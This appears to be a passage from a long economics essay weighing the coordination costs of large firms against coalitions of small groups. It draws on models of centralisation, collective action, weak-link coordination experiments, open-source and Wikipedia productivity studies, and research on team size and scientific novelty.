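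In their model, each division has an ideal design *θ*, which only its manager knows, and ends up with a design *d*. The American division's profit is a constant minus

(*d*₁ − *θ*₁)² + *δ*(*d*₁ − *d*₂)²

The first part is the loss from a poor local fit, and the second is the loss from a mismatch with Japan. The larger *δ* is, the more matching matters. Managers put a weight *λ* on their own division's profit and 1 − *λ* on the other's, with *λ* between ½ and 1, while head office cares about total profit. Nobody can verify what a manager says. Under centralisation, the managers report to head office, which chooses both designs. Under decentralisation, they talk to each other and then each chooses one.

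Managers therefore exaggerate. Suppose the American ideal is 10, the Japanese ideal is 0 on average and *δ*, the importance of matching, is 1. A head office that believed the truth would choose about 6 for America and 4 for Japan. An American manager who cares only about his own division would prefer head office to believe 15, so that it chose 9 and 6. If *δ* rises to 9, head office pays less attention to local conditions, and he would want it to believe 19. With his Japanese colleague, he would want to exaggerate less as *δ* rises. He would like the colleague to believe 30 when *δ* is 1 but only 21 when it is 9, because a colleague who badly needs to match will adjust without much prompting. Listeners know about these motives and discount what they hear, so only rough information gets through. As matching becomes more important, reports to head office convey less and talk between divisions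 conveys more, until they are almost equally informative.

Decentralisation does better at any finite value of *δ*, which measures how much matching matters, if the weight *λ* that managers put on their own division's profit is between ½ and 17/28. At 17/28, they value their own division's profit about one and a half times as much as the other's. If managers are more selfish than that, centralisation does better once matching matters enough. These results assume that the divisions are alike, though Alonso and colleagues find that decentralisation can also do better when one is somewhat larger.

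However, the advantage of decentralisation can be tiny. With *λ* at 0.6 and *δ* at 4, the model gives an expected loss of 0.4955 under centralisation and 0.4952 under decentralisation, relative to the combined variance of the two ideals. If the managers are completely selfish (*λ* = 1), the losses are 0.539 and 0.567, so centralisation is about 5% better. The model is a good reason to doubt that close coordination always needs a boss, but not a reason to expect large gains from doing without one.

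At General Motors, for example, president Alfred Sloan set up a committee in 1923 where engineers from the divisions exchanged ideas, while each division kept control of its own work. In the 1980s and early 1990s, PepsiCo similarly let the presidents of its three restaurant chains decide on joint projects. Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008) adds that older arguments for delegation relied on the difficulty of sending information to the top. Easier communication weakens those arguments, but it does not stop managers from exaggerating.

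The model also assumes that once head office has given a manager the right to decide, it cannot take that right back before he uses it. Real head offices usually can, and Williamson doubted their promise not to.

### Small teams inside a large firm

A firm can give its managers fewer reasons to interfere by setting fixed interfaces between teams. Amazon became known in the early 2000s for "two-pizza teams", small enough to feed with two pizzas and usually fewer than ten people. Steve Yegge, a former Amazon engineer, recalled in a 2011 post that around 2002 the company's founder, Jeff Bezos, ordered all teams to share data and functions only through software interfaces. A team could then change its own program without meeting the others, as long as the interface still worked.

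The order shows an advantage of having a boss, since a coalition would have had to negotiate the same standard. But coordination still took work. Yegge remembered that a fault report might pass through twenty services before reaching the team responsible. Colin Bryar and Bill Carr, two former Amazon executives, wrote in *Working Backwards* (2021) that small teams worked best in product development, and that size mattered less than having a capable leader who worked on nothing else.

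Lockheed went further by separating a whole unit from the rest of the company. Its Skunk Works, which the engineer Kelly Johnson set up in 1943, designed and built the prototype of an American jet fighter, the XP-80, in 143 days. Johnson's rules gave the unit's manager almost complete control of a project, had him report to a division president or higher, kept the number of people involved very low, and strictly limited outsiders' access. Secrecy may also have protected the unit from the rest of Lockheed, because few people there knew enough to interfere. *More on Selective Intervention* similarly argues that distance from the facts can restrain top managers, as can unions and concern for their reputation. At Oticon, a Danish hearing-aid maker, such restraints were evidently too weak, and intervention from above made its very flat organisation hard to sustain.

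Skunk Works was like a small firm in some respects, but Lockheed paid the group's staff and had factories that could build a successful design in quantity. An independent group of the same size would have had to find the money and the factories elsewhere.

### When the connections change

Fixed interfaces have their own drawback, which Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark described in *Architectural Innovation* (1990). They distinguish a product's components from its architecture, the way the components fit together. A company that makes ceiling fans knows about blades and motors, but a portable fan combines similar parts differently. Engineers organised by component talk mostly about the connections that mattered in the old design and learn to ignore the rest, which saves time until the architecture changes.

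Henderson and Clark studied makers of aligners, machines that help transfer circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for aligners that pressed the pattern against the wafer. A newer type left a tiny gap between the two, which made accuracy depend on how several parts of the machine worked together. Kasper offered this feature but treated it as a small addition to the old design. When customers complained, its engineers blamed the customers' own processes. They also inspected a successful machine from Canon and dismissed it as a copy of theirs. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

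Kasper was a small company, so its failure is not evidence that size itself is a disadvantage. An established organisation of any size can have this problem, while a newcomer has no old structure to unlearn. Large firms are more exposed only to the extent that they divide work among more specialists and rely more on fixed channels between them.

The programmer Melvin Conway described a related pattern, now called Conway's law, in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968). The structure of a system copies the lines of communication in the organisation that designs it. In one of his examples, an organisation assigned five people to write one compiler (a program that translates code for a computer) and three to write another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three. If team boundaries shape the product, a firm that wants a different architecture may have to reorganise first. A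 boss can order a reorganisation, whereas the members of a coalition must all agree to change their standard, unless an outsider starts a new one.

### When the copy works

A large firm has the best chance of copying a small group when a unit's work connects to the rest of the firm through a few stable interfaces and its results are easy to measure separately. Head office then has little reason to interfere, and it can reward the unit without arguing over who deserves the credit. Something besides a promise should also keep head office from interfering, such as secrecy or the damage to its reputation if it breaks its word. If the units have to match each other closely, their managers need to care about each other's results almost as much as their own.

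A large firm's attempt to run itself as many small ones is likely to fail where the staff expect a large share of a rare success, as Houston's oil explorers did, or where several units can claim the same success. It is also risky where the next product may need different connections between the parts, because nobody can settle those connections in advance.

Some large firms have responded by buying only part of the small company. General Motors took an 11% stake in Teknowledge, an artificial-intelligence company, in 1984, explaining that an outright purchase would "kill the goose that laid the golden egg". *Business Week*, which Williamson cites, counted 140 such partial investments in 1983, up from 30 in 1980. The smaller company keeps its owners and their incentives, but the investor cannot settle a disagreement by giving an order.

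## What does it cost a coalition to act together?

Members of a coalition keep their own profits, so no head office can go back on a promise to share them. But nobody can order a reluctant member to contribute. In the inequality, *D* therefore covers the hours members spend bargaining, their precautions against partners who might exploit them, and the benefits they forgo because some of them hold back. Members may hold back because they hope others will contribute instead, or because they doubt that others will do their part.

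### Small groups and shared benefits

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups supply shared benefits more readily than large ones. Suppose a lighthouse would cost 30 and save the shipping companies that use a harbour 120 between them. With three equal companies, each saves 40 and would gain even if it paid for the whole lighthouse. With twelve, each saves only 10, so none will build it alone, although the total saving is the same. They could split the bill at 2.5 each, but any company could refuse to pay and still get the light, which economists call free riding.

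A group is more likely to act if its members are unequal. If one of the twelve companies owns half the ships, it saves 60 and will build the lighthouse by itself, while the other eleven use it for free. Olson expected the largest members of a small group to pay more than their share. He also observed that when large groups do act, they usually give contributors something extra, such as cheap insurance for members of a farmers' association.

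The example holds the total saving at 120 however many companies share it. If each company saved 10 however many there were, a busier harbour would have more money available for the same lighthouse. Oliver and Marwell (1988) see this property, which they call jointness of supply, as the key issue in the dispute over Olson's argument. It means roughly that extra users don't add to the cost of a benefit or reduce what others get from it.

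In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, Esteban and Ray (2001) show that Olson's conclusion that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests" can fail even when members have to divide a fixed benefit. In their model, groups compete for a prize, such as a favourable law, and a group's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total effort. Olson had treated each extra hour of effort as being as easy to give as the one before. But for a volunteer with a job and a family, the tenth hour in a week is much harder to find than the first. Eighty people may therefore find it easier to give one hour each than ten people would to give eight.

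For a group of 80 competing with a group of 10, their equations give the larger group these chances of winning:

| Cost of a member's effort | Fixed prize, divided among members | Prize that every member enjoys in full |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to effort | 11% | 50% |
| Rises with the square of effort | 50% | 74% |
| Rises with the cube of effort | 67% | 80% |

Olson's result appears only where the group divides a fixed prize and each extra unit of effort costs the same. Free riding persists in the other cases, with each member of the larger group still contributing less than each member of the smaller one. When members divide a fixed prize, each member of the larger group also expects to end up with less, even if the group wins more often. Esteban and Ray suggest that as members contribute more, costs rise steeply for poor groups, which mostly give time, and more gently for rich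 ones, which can give money. They therefore expect campaigns over welfare payments to involve large groups and campaigns over tariffs to involve small ones.

The empirical evidence is mixed as well. *Group Size and Collective Action* examines 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas whose residents jointly guard community forests. Medium-sized villages did this much better than small or large ones. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports that laboratory groups of up to 100 people provided a public good much as small groups did, even though one person's contribution made almost no difference. Free riding does harm coalitions, but the number of members is a poor guide to how much.

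### Sums, best efforts and weak links

In all these examples, the members' contributions add up, as they do in a fundraising appeal. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. A search for a vaccine depends on the best single effort, since a second formula that works less well adds little. Other benefits depend on the lowest contribution. Hirshleifer's example, which Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011) retell in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, is a flat island called Anarchia, where each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds a dike along its stretch of coast. If the sea comes over any one dike, the whole island floods.

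Adding members makes a coalition more likely to succeed if it needs only one of them to succeed, but less likely if it needs all of them to. If ten laboratories each have a 10% chance of finding a vaccine, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If an island stays dry only when all ten landowners keep their dikes high enough, and each has a 95% chance of doing so, the chance that the island stays dry is 60%.

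Incentives also differ. A laboratory may stay out of the search if it expects a rival to succeed. A landowner on Anarchia gains little by skimping while his neighbours build high, because his land will flood too. But he gains nothing by building higher than the lowest dike, so what he builds depends on what he expects of everyone else. Weak-link tasks are common in ordinary work. An aircraft cannot leave until the slowest ground crew has finished, and a paper has to wait for its slowest co-author.

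### How much trust a weak-link task needs

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) describes an experiment with students at Texas A&M University. In each round, every member of a group chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A higher number stood for more effort and cost the player more, but everyone's earnings rose with the lowest number in the group. If all chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if all chose 1, each earned $0.70. A player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. The experimenters announced the lowest number after each round.

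All seven groups of 14 to 16 students failed to reach the efficient result, in which every player chooses 7. After the third round, the lowest choice in every group was 1, and by the tenth round 72% of the students were choosing 1, according to Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*. Students did far better in fixed pairs, and 12 of 14 pairs reached the efficient result. These students had already played in the large groups, so the difference can't come from the kind of people involved.

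Some of the large groups also played a version in which a high choice cost nothing. There, 84% of the students chose 7 immediately, and 96% did so by the fifth round. Although the students had just seen nearly everyone choose 7 when it was free, their choices fell again once the experimenters brought the cost back, and within five rounds 84% had reached 1.

A player in a group where everyone else chooses 7 earns most by choosing 7 too, so free riding doesn't explain the collapse. Crawford points out that a player who recognises 7 as the sensible choice must also believe that everyone else will find it obvious, and that they will expect the rest of the group to find it obvious.

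The payoffs in Weber (2006), *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, make it possible to calculate how much trust this takes. They are the same as in the earlier experiment, but $0.40 lower. In dollars, a player earns

0.20 × (lowest choice) − 0.10 × (own choice) + 0.20

Choosing 1 brings in 0.30 whatever the others do. Choosing 7 brings in 0.90 if all the others choose 7, but loses 0.30 if anyone chooses 1. If *q* is the chance that all the others choose 7, then 7 is the better choice when

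0.90*q* − 0.30(1 − *q*) > 0.30

which means that *q* must exceed one half. In a pair, a player only has to think it more likely than not that the partner will choose 7. In a larger group, several people all have to come through. If they choose independently between 7 and 1, and each picks 7 with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* − 1 of them do is *p*^(*n*−1). A member of a group of four therefore has to be more than 79% sure of each of the others. In a group of sixteen, 90% confidence in each person isn't enough, since it gives only about a one-in-five chance that all fifteen choose 7.

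Weber pooled results from several experiments that used variants of this game. The table shows what groups of each size had reached by the fifth round, next to the trust the calculation requires.

| Group size | Number of groups | Everyone chose 7 | At least one person chose 1 | Trust needed in each other member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% | 50% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% | 71% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% | 87% |
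| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% | 91% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% | 95% |

The calculation is a simplification, because players can also choose the numbers in between and they learn from earlier rounds. But it helps explain why the results worsen so early. Adding one person to a pair raises the required trust by 21 percentage points, while going from nine members to sixteen raises it by less than four.

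Lowering the cost of effort helps less than one might expect. If a high choice cost half as much, *q* would have to exceed only one quarter, but each member of a group of sixteen would still need to be 91% sure of every other member. Talking beforehand and appointing a leader help very small groups, but Riedl and colleagues describe the results for somewhat larger ones as mixed. An order from a boss might therefore not be enough if employees doubt that their colleagues will follow it. Large firms also have weak-link tasks, so these experiments are relevant to *L* as well as *D*. A firm, however, can also change people's pay or replace them.

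### Starting small and choosing partners

Weber was puzzled that large groups nearly always fail to coordinate in the laboratory while many large organisations seem to coordinate well. Most organisations start small, so he tried starting with small groups and adding members. In each session he assembled twelve students, but only two played at first. After five or six rounds he began adding the others, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew. In nine sessions the newcomers had seen the lowest choice in every earlier round. In three they had waited in another room and knew nothing about the earlier rounds. Five further groups played with all twelve members from the start.

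The lowest choice fell to 1 in all five groups that started with twelve members. It also fell to 1 in all three groups whose newcomers didn't know the history, by the time they had eight members. Of the nine groups with informed newcomers, three still had a lowest choice of 7 when the twelfth member joined, three had lowest choices of 5, 4 and 3, and three had fallen to 1. Even those last three had stayed above 1 until they had at least nine members, a size at which groups in the earlier experiments had always failed.

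The evidence that slow growth helps is encouraging but limited. If each session counts as one observation, a cautious choice because participants influence each other, the difference between the grown groups and those that started large is only weakly significant. Growth remained risky throughout, and 24 of the 34 falls in the lowest choice happened just as someone joined. One group came to expect the lowest choice to drop by one with each newcomer, and several members lowered their own choices in advance.

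People in charge may also underestimate how slowly they need to expand a group. In a follow-up experiment, Weber let one student in each session act as manager and decide when to add members. All four managers expanded too fast, and the lowest choice fell. Two then started again at a slower pace and brought their groups to twelve members with lowest choices of 6 and 7.

Riedl and colleagues let players choose whom to deal with. In each round, players picked a number from 1 to 7 and named the members they wanted as partners. Two people became partners only if both agreed. A player's earnings depended on the lowest number picked by him or any of his partners. They also rose with how many partners he had, so dropping people was costly. Groups had 8 or 24 members and played 30 rounds.

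In the groups of 24 that could not choose their partners, the lowest number chosen was 1 in every round. In the groups that could, at least 98% of players chose 7 from the ninth round until the last, when a few switched to other numbers. In the first round, 88% of all possible partnerships formed. By the third round the share had fallen to 59%, because players refused to deal with people who had chosen low numbers. It then recovered and stayed at or above 97% from the eleventh round on. These groups ended up almost as connected as those with no choice of partners, but their players made a high effort.

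The results for groups of eight support the same conclusion, although three of the eight groups without a choice of partners also reached 7 for a time. When players could choose partners, nine of ten groups reached 7 within ten rounds and the tenth came close. Players cut off the lowest contributor among their partners in 38.5% of cases, and 72% of the people they cut off chose a higher number next time. In just over half of all cases, cutting someone off reduced the player's own earnings in that round. Players therefore often gave up earnings to exclude others, as people in other experiments do to punish free riders.

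*Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result from an experiment in which players could leave a group and groups could merge. In most communities, small groups with high effort formed first and grew into large ones, and players who had been doubtful changed their minds. Only three communities of 24 players took part in each version of the experiment.

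Coalitions could use these findings, since their members can usually choose whom to work with, while a department in a large firm generally has to work with the departments it is given. But two features of the experiment by Riedl and colleagues may be hard to reproduce. Players could see every choice made in earlier rounds, even by people they had never dealt with, and excluding someone fully protected the players who remained. Landowners on Anarchia can refuse to speak to a neighbour with a low dike, but the water from his land will still reach theirs. Safety agreements among AI developers have the same weakness if an accident at an excluded company can harm the others.

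### Avoiding the bargaining

A coalition also needs fewer resources to act together if its members have less to negotiate. In *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm* (2002), the legal scholar Yochai Benkler asked how thousands of volunteers could produce software together without prices or managers to direct them. (The penguin is the mascot of Linux, a free operating system.) Coase's theory covered two ways to organise production, firms and markets, and Benkler proposed a third, which he called peer production.

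Yochai Benkler argued that peer production works under three conditions. The task must be modular. Many of the parts must be small enough for someone with a spare half hour to finish one. And checking and combining the contributions must take little effort. One of his examples is a NASA project that asked volunteers to mark craters on pictures of Mars. In its first six months, more than 85,000 people visited the website and made over 1.9 million entries. Several people marked each crater, and software averaged their answers. The averages were almost indistinguishable from an experienced geologist's answers. Averaging also limited the harm one careless volunteer could do, so the project avoided the weak-link problem.

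Benkler thought peer production had an advantage in matching people with work. A manager has to find out who is good at what and who has time, whereas volunteers already know this about themselves and can pick a job that suits them. They sometimes misjudge their abilities, so the project still needs a way to reject bad work. The project can also choose from everyone who is interested, while a firm can assign only the people it employs or hires for the purpose.

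This kind of collaboration would not work if contributors had to negotiate for permission to build on each other's work. Fifty contributors would need 1,225 separate agreements for each to have one with every other. An open licence replaces these with one standard text that lets anyone use, change and pass on the work without asking, as long as they follow its terms. Some open licences also require anyone who distributes a changed version to release it on the same terms, so a member can't distribute an improved version of the others' work and deny them the right to use and change it.

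The licence also solves a pricing problem that the nineteenth-century economist Augustin Cournot identified. Suppose a product needs permission from several owners and has 120 − *P* buyers when their fees total *P*. A single owner earns most by charging 60, which brings in 60 buyers and 3,600 in revenue. If five owners set their fees separately, each ignores the sales that the other four lose when he raises his fee. The fees then total 100, only 20 people buy, and the five owners earn 2,000 between them. Lower fees would leave both the buyers and the owners better off. The owners could achieve this by merging into one firm or agreeing to pool their rights. An open licence does it by setting every fee to zero, which suits people who don't need to earn money from the fee.

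These savings have limits. Before strangers can work on separate parts, somebody has to design the interfaces, usually a founder or a small group who talk to each other often. Someone also has to decide which contributions to accept, and Benkler acknowledged that this may call for a modest hierarchy. The approach suits software and other information best because copies cost almost nothing. Volunteers who wanted to build a car would need a factory, and whoever paid for it would want a contract.

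### Hold-up and unpaid work

Investments that are useful only within a partnership leave a coalition open to hold-up. A partner who has made one would lose money by leaving, so the other side can demand better terms. Suppose a supplier buys a mould for 60 that fits only one customer's product, and making the parts costs another 40. The customer has promised to pay 110, but offers 55 once the supplier has the mould. Accepting leaves the supplier with 15 after the cost of making the parts, while selling the mould as scrap would bring in only 10. The supplier accepts and loses 45 on the whole deal.

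A supplier who expects this may ask for money in advance, insist on a long contract, buy a general-purpose machine that does the job less well, or turn the work down. Such precautions add to *D* even if no customer breaks a promise. Fixed interfaces reduce the danger, because the supplier can sell a standard part to other customers and the customer can buy it from other suppliers. Hold-up is most serious where partners have to adapt closely to each other, which is also where they need the most conversations.

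It is harder to say how often hold-up happens. For years, the standard example was General Motors and Fisher Body, which made car bodies. They signed a ten-year contract in 1919, and GM bought the rest of the company in 1926. Benjamin Klein and two colleagues argued in 1978 that Fisher had exploited the contract, partly by refusing to put its plants near GM's. In 2000 Coase replied that this had never happened. GM had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919, and Fisher had built plants close to GM's. If Coase was right, the two companies got along, and the best-known example of hold-up is mistaken. The risk could still be real, since partners who fear hold-up avoid the deals in which it could occur, but its cost is difficult to measure.

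Open licences protect well against one kind of hold-up. A member who threatens to withdraw can't take back code that is already public, and the others can copy the latest version and carry on, though without his knowledge of how the code works. A company that has trained its staff and built its products around a shared program may put up with a lot before leaving.

Free riding also does less harm in software than at Olson's harbour, because extra users don't wear out a program. Benkler therefore thought that a project could manage without help from most of its users, as long as enough people found some small part of it interesting. His argument is less convincing for work that is dull or can't be split into small parts, such as checking old code for security flaws. OpenSSL, a free program that encrypted the traffic of a large share of the world's websites, received about $2,000 a year in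 donations before April 2014. That month, researchers disclosed a flaw in it, called Heartbleed, that let attackers read passwords and other data from the memory of affected servers. About a dozen large technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, then agreed to pay for work on OpenSSL and similar projects, much as Olson would have expected the biggest shipping company to pay for the lighthouse.

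## Do measurements show that small groups do better?

In studies that compare teams doing similar work, small groups usually produce more per person but less in total. Larger firms, however, tend to be more productive per worker than smaller ones. Researchers disagree about whether small or large groups come up with more new ideas. The results are hard to interpret because large and small groups also differ in age, in the people they attract and in how much competition they face.

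### Whole firms

Canbäck studied 784 listed American manufacturers with sales above $500 million and found that the costs and benefits of size tend to cancel out. He measured their growth from 1993 to 1998 and their profitability, which he defined as return on equity minus the cost of equity. Company accounts don't list coordination costs, so he used the number of management levels to represent distorted communication, the company's age and its officers' years of service to represent insularity, and research spending as a share of sales to represent weak incentives.

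Both the costs he measured and economies of scale rose with company size. A company one standard deviation higher on his measure of scale economies was about half a standard deviation more profitable. A company one standard deviation more insular grew 0.61 standard deviations more slowly.

However, the number of management levels, the closest stand-in for coordination cost, gave the weakest result, and its link to performance was inconclusive (p = 21%). Canbäck estimated eight links from bureaucratic costs to growth or profit, and only two of the estimates are more than twice their standard error. One connects insularity with slower growth, but old companies may grow slowly because their markets are mature. The other connects research spending with lower profit, but research spending reduces the year's accounting profit whether or not it reflects incentives. Many figures were also missing,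 and he knew the number of management levels for only 386 of the companies.

Large firms mostly do better in comparisons that include smaller ones. *Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2012) used interviews to score more than 10,000 organisations in 20 countries on how they monitor work, set targets and reward people. Larger firms scored higher on average. *Cross-Country Differences in Productivity* (Bartelsman, Haltiwanger and Scarpetta, 2013) found that the more productive firms in an industry tend to employ more people. It estimated that this makes labour productivity in American manufacturing about 50% higher than if workers were spread among firms at random.

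Good firms win customers and expand while bad ones shrink or close, so these averages don't show that growing makes a firm more productive. In an experiment in India, reported in *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom and other colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen textile plants. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years the firms had opened more plants. Better management therefore led to growth, which would make large firms look more productive even if size itself didn't help them. The averages are still evidence against a strong version of the case for small groups. If coordination costs rose steeply at ordinary firm sizes, productive firms would lose their lead as they grew, and the largest firms would not be the most productive on average.

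### Two opposite answers from open-source software

Open-source repositories record who changed what and when, which allows a closer look at teams. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?*, found that output rises faster than the number of people. They divided each project's history into five-day windows, counted the active developers, *c*, and their commits, *R* (a commit is a saved batch of changes), and fitted the formula *R* ∝ *c*^*β*. Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, reported an average *β* of about 4/3 across 164 projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors, so doubling the number of active developers would multiply output by about 2.5.

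Ingo Scholtes and colleagues (2016), in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, reached the opposite conclusion from 58 popular projects with more than 50 developers each. They measured the amount of text each commit changed, and counted everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days as a member of the team. By Maillart and Sornette's account, output per member fell in proportion to team size to the power of 0.86. A team twice as large would produce 45% less per member and only 10% more in total. (Maillart and Sornette were defending their own result, but they report these figures without disputing the calculation.)

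Both ways of counting a team can distort the result. Sornette and his co-authors count a developer only if he commits something within the five days. In the week before a release, more people are active and each of them probably also works harder, so output per active developer can rise without anyone benefiting from the larger group. Scholtes and colleagues count someone who corrected a typo nine months ago as a full member. A popular project with many such contributors will look unproductive per head, even if its regular developers work as well as those on a smaller project.

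Both sides suggested that their results differed because they had studied different projects. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) tested this by applying each side's method to both sets of projects. The table shows in how many projects output rose faster than team size.

| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's original | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
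| Sornette's, keeping all slopes | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's original | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Scholtes's, without the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The choice of method matters more than the choice of projects. Gut and Goldman also identified a bias in each method. They could reproduce the 2014 figures only by assuming that Sornette and his co-authors had averaged only periods when the slope differed clearly from zero. A slope of zero means that extra people added no output, so this filter removed many of the periods least favourable to large teams. Scholtes and colleagues began measuring at each project's first commit, but developers often write code privately and upload it in bulk when they publish a project, which makes the first few people look much more productive than they were. Correcting both biases narrowed the gap between the two methods to 49 percentage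 points.

Even a correct *β* above 1 would not show that people work better in large groups. Sornette and colleagues offer two explanations for it. The first is that developers prompt each other to do more. The second is that a few people contribute most of the work, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. Suppose that 99 developers make 10 commits each and one makes 1,000. In a single project, they make 1,990 commits in total, or about 20 per head. If they split into ten projects of ten people, nine of the projects make 100 commits each, or 10 per head, and the tenth makes 1,090. On the second explanation, the typical small project looks half as productive as the large one, but merging the projects would not add any commits.

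The projects in the 2014 study were also survivors. The study acknowledges that they were top performers from a much larger pool, so large projects that attracted many people and then stalled may be missing.

Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, including Scholtes, tried to avoid the sampling problem in *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022). They divided GitHub projects into ten size bands, from 2 to 1,711 members, and sampled a similar number of projects from most bands, 201 in all. They also excluded the largest and smallest commits and used several measures of output. Doubling a team reduced output per member by 22% to 30%, so total output rose by 40% to 56%.

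That estimate holds constant how many colleagues' code each developer edits and how much of the editing is of other people's code. Both are aspects of coordination that may change with team size, so holding them constant could hide part of the effect. Team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation in output per member, and output per member varied by a factor of thousands among the smallest teams, so knowing only a team's size would help little in predicting its productivity.

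The two sides disagree mostly about small projects, and less about large ones than their titles suggest. Maillart and Sornette report that *β* falls to about 1 or less once more than 30 to 50 developers are active, so even in their data the gain in output per head disappears. For small projects, Gote and colleagues found some signs that output per member peaks at 7 or 19 people, but only on two of their eight measures, and the peak disappeared once they accounted for who edits whose code.

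All these studies count changes to code, and a change may be worth a lot or nothing. Gut and Goldman describe an analysis by Lavazza and colleagues that measured commercial software in function points, a measure of what a program does for its users. In most cases, the analysis could not establish either economies or diseconomies of scale. The program that researchers use to read a repository can also affect the results. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!...I did it again*, repeated three influential repository studies with four such programs, and the choice of program changed the conclusion of one study.

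### Arguments on Wikipedia

In *What makes Individual I's a Collective We; Coordination mechanisms & costs*, Yoon, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared Wikipedia articles by the number of people who had ever edited them, *N*. They counted reverts, in which one editor completely undoes another's work, and measured the length of the talk pages where editors discuss an article. To measure supervision, they counted actions by administrators and bots, which are programs that enforce simple rules.

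| Activity | Grows with *N* to the power of | Effect of doubling the contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | 1.01 | × 2.0 |
| Reverts | 1.31 | × 2.5 |
| Length of talk pages | about 1.3 | × 2.5 |
| Actions by administrators | about 0.9 | × 1.9 |
| Actions by bots | about 0.7 | × 1.6 |

Each contributor makes about as many edits on a large article as on a small one, but others undo a larger share of the edits on the large article. According to the fitted formulas, editors revert about 7% of edits on an article with 100 contributors, 14% with 1,000 and 29% with 10,000. Yoon and colleagues extrapolate these formulas and calculate that reverts would equal edits at about 642,000 contributors. That is far beyond the range of their data, so the calculation is an illustration of the formulas, not a forecast of collapse.

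Supervision grows more slowly than the number of contributors because editors form clusters, and administrators and bots deal with clusters rather than with each pair of editors. The number of clusters grows with about the 0.7 power of the number of people in the network, and the number of administrators and bots grows almost in proportion to the number of clusters. This fits the pair counts for a hierarchy, but grouping does not stop people inside the clusters from arguing more.

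The main weakness of this evidence is that some subjects attract both more editors and more disputes. The article on George W. Bush has the most contributors, and people would probably argue about it even if far fewer could edit it. A better test would follow the same article as it gains contributors, or compare articles on equally controversial subjects. Some reverts also remove vandalism, which results from letting anyone edit, not from the difficulty of coordinating people who share an aim.

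### An experiment with soap makers

Random assignment removes this problem because it makes a team's size independent of its subject and popularity. In *Scaling Up, Splitting Apart*, Barboni, Bohsali and Giannone (2026) formed 206 teams from 1,582 women in rural India and taught them to make soap. They randomly assigned each village teams of 5, 8 or 12 members. The table gives approximate averages, adjusted for differences between the teams. The last column averages each team's rate, so it can't be calculated from the other columns.

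| Members | Bars per team | Bars per member | Total meeting time | Bars per member per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.9 | 1.2 | 63 minutes | 1.48 |
| 8 | 10.5 | 1.3 | 83 minutes | 1.23 |
| 12 | 17.7 | 1.5 | 130 minutes | 0.96 |

In Barboni and colleagues' study, women in the smallest teams made about 53% more soap per hour than those in the largest. (The paper's text says 62%, which doesn't match its own table.) The 53% difference is significant only at the 10% level, and the difference between teams of 8 and 12 is not significant. Members of the largest teams made slightly more bars of soap each, but they spent twice as long in meetings. The study doesn't test the difference in bars per member, so it may be chance. Still, the figures show that either size can have the higher output per person, depending on whether the calculation includes people's time.

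The experiment also recorded who talked to whom. In teams of every size, a woman actively talked with about one teammate, and the largest teams tended to split into separate clusters. Smaller teams were more likely to agree on who should do which task. Teams of 12 split much less if their members had started with more education, business experience and access to phones, and the most successful team was a large one. The disadvantage of size therefore depended partly on how well the members could organise themselves.

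These results may not apply to established companies. The teams were new, had no manager and made very little soap. Only 116 of them reported producing any, and a Covid lockdown interrupted the study for about six weeks. A firm with paid staff might have solved the communication problem by appointing a supervisor.

### Do small teams have newer ideas?

Counting bars of soap or lines of code treats routine work and new ideas alike. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans published the best-known study of novelty and team size in *Nature* in 2019, after a preprint called *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017). They scored 65 million papers, patents and software projects by how later work cites them. For a scientific paper, the score is

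*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

*F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both, and *R* is the number that cite the references but not the paper. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, the score is 0.4. A high score suggests that the paper replaced its sources and so "disrupted" its field, and a negative score that it developed existing work. Papers by larger teams had lower scores on average but more citations.

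In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) argue that small teams look more disruptive largely because their papers cite fewer references. If a later paper has a 5% chance of citing any particular reference, it has a 23% chance of citing at least one of five references and an 87% chance of citing at least one of forty. A paper with forty references will therefore look less disruptive than one with five. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until papers by teams of every size had equally long lists, larger teams became the more disruptive ones. They call this a demonstration rather than proof of cause, because deleting references also changes what the score compares.

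They then proposed another measure, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. This measure also rises with team size, and it identifies celebrated work, such as Nobel Prize papers, better than *D* does. The Nobel Prize papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for similar papers that won no prize.

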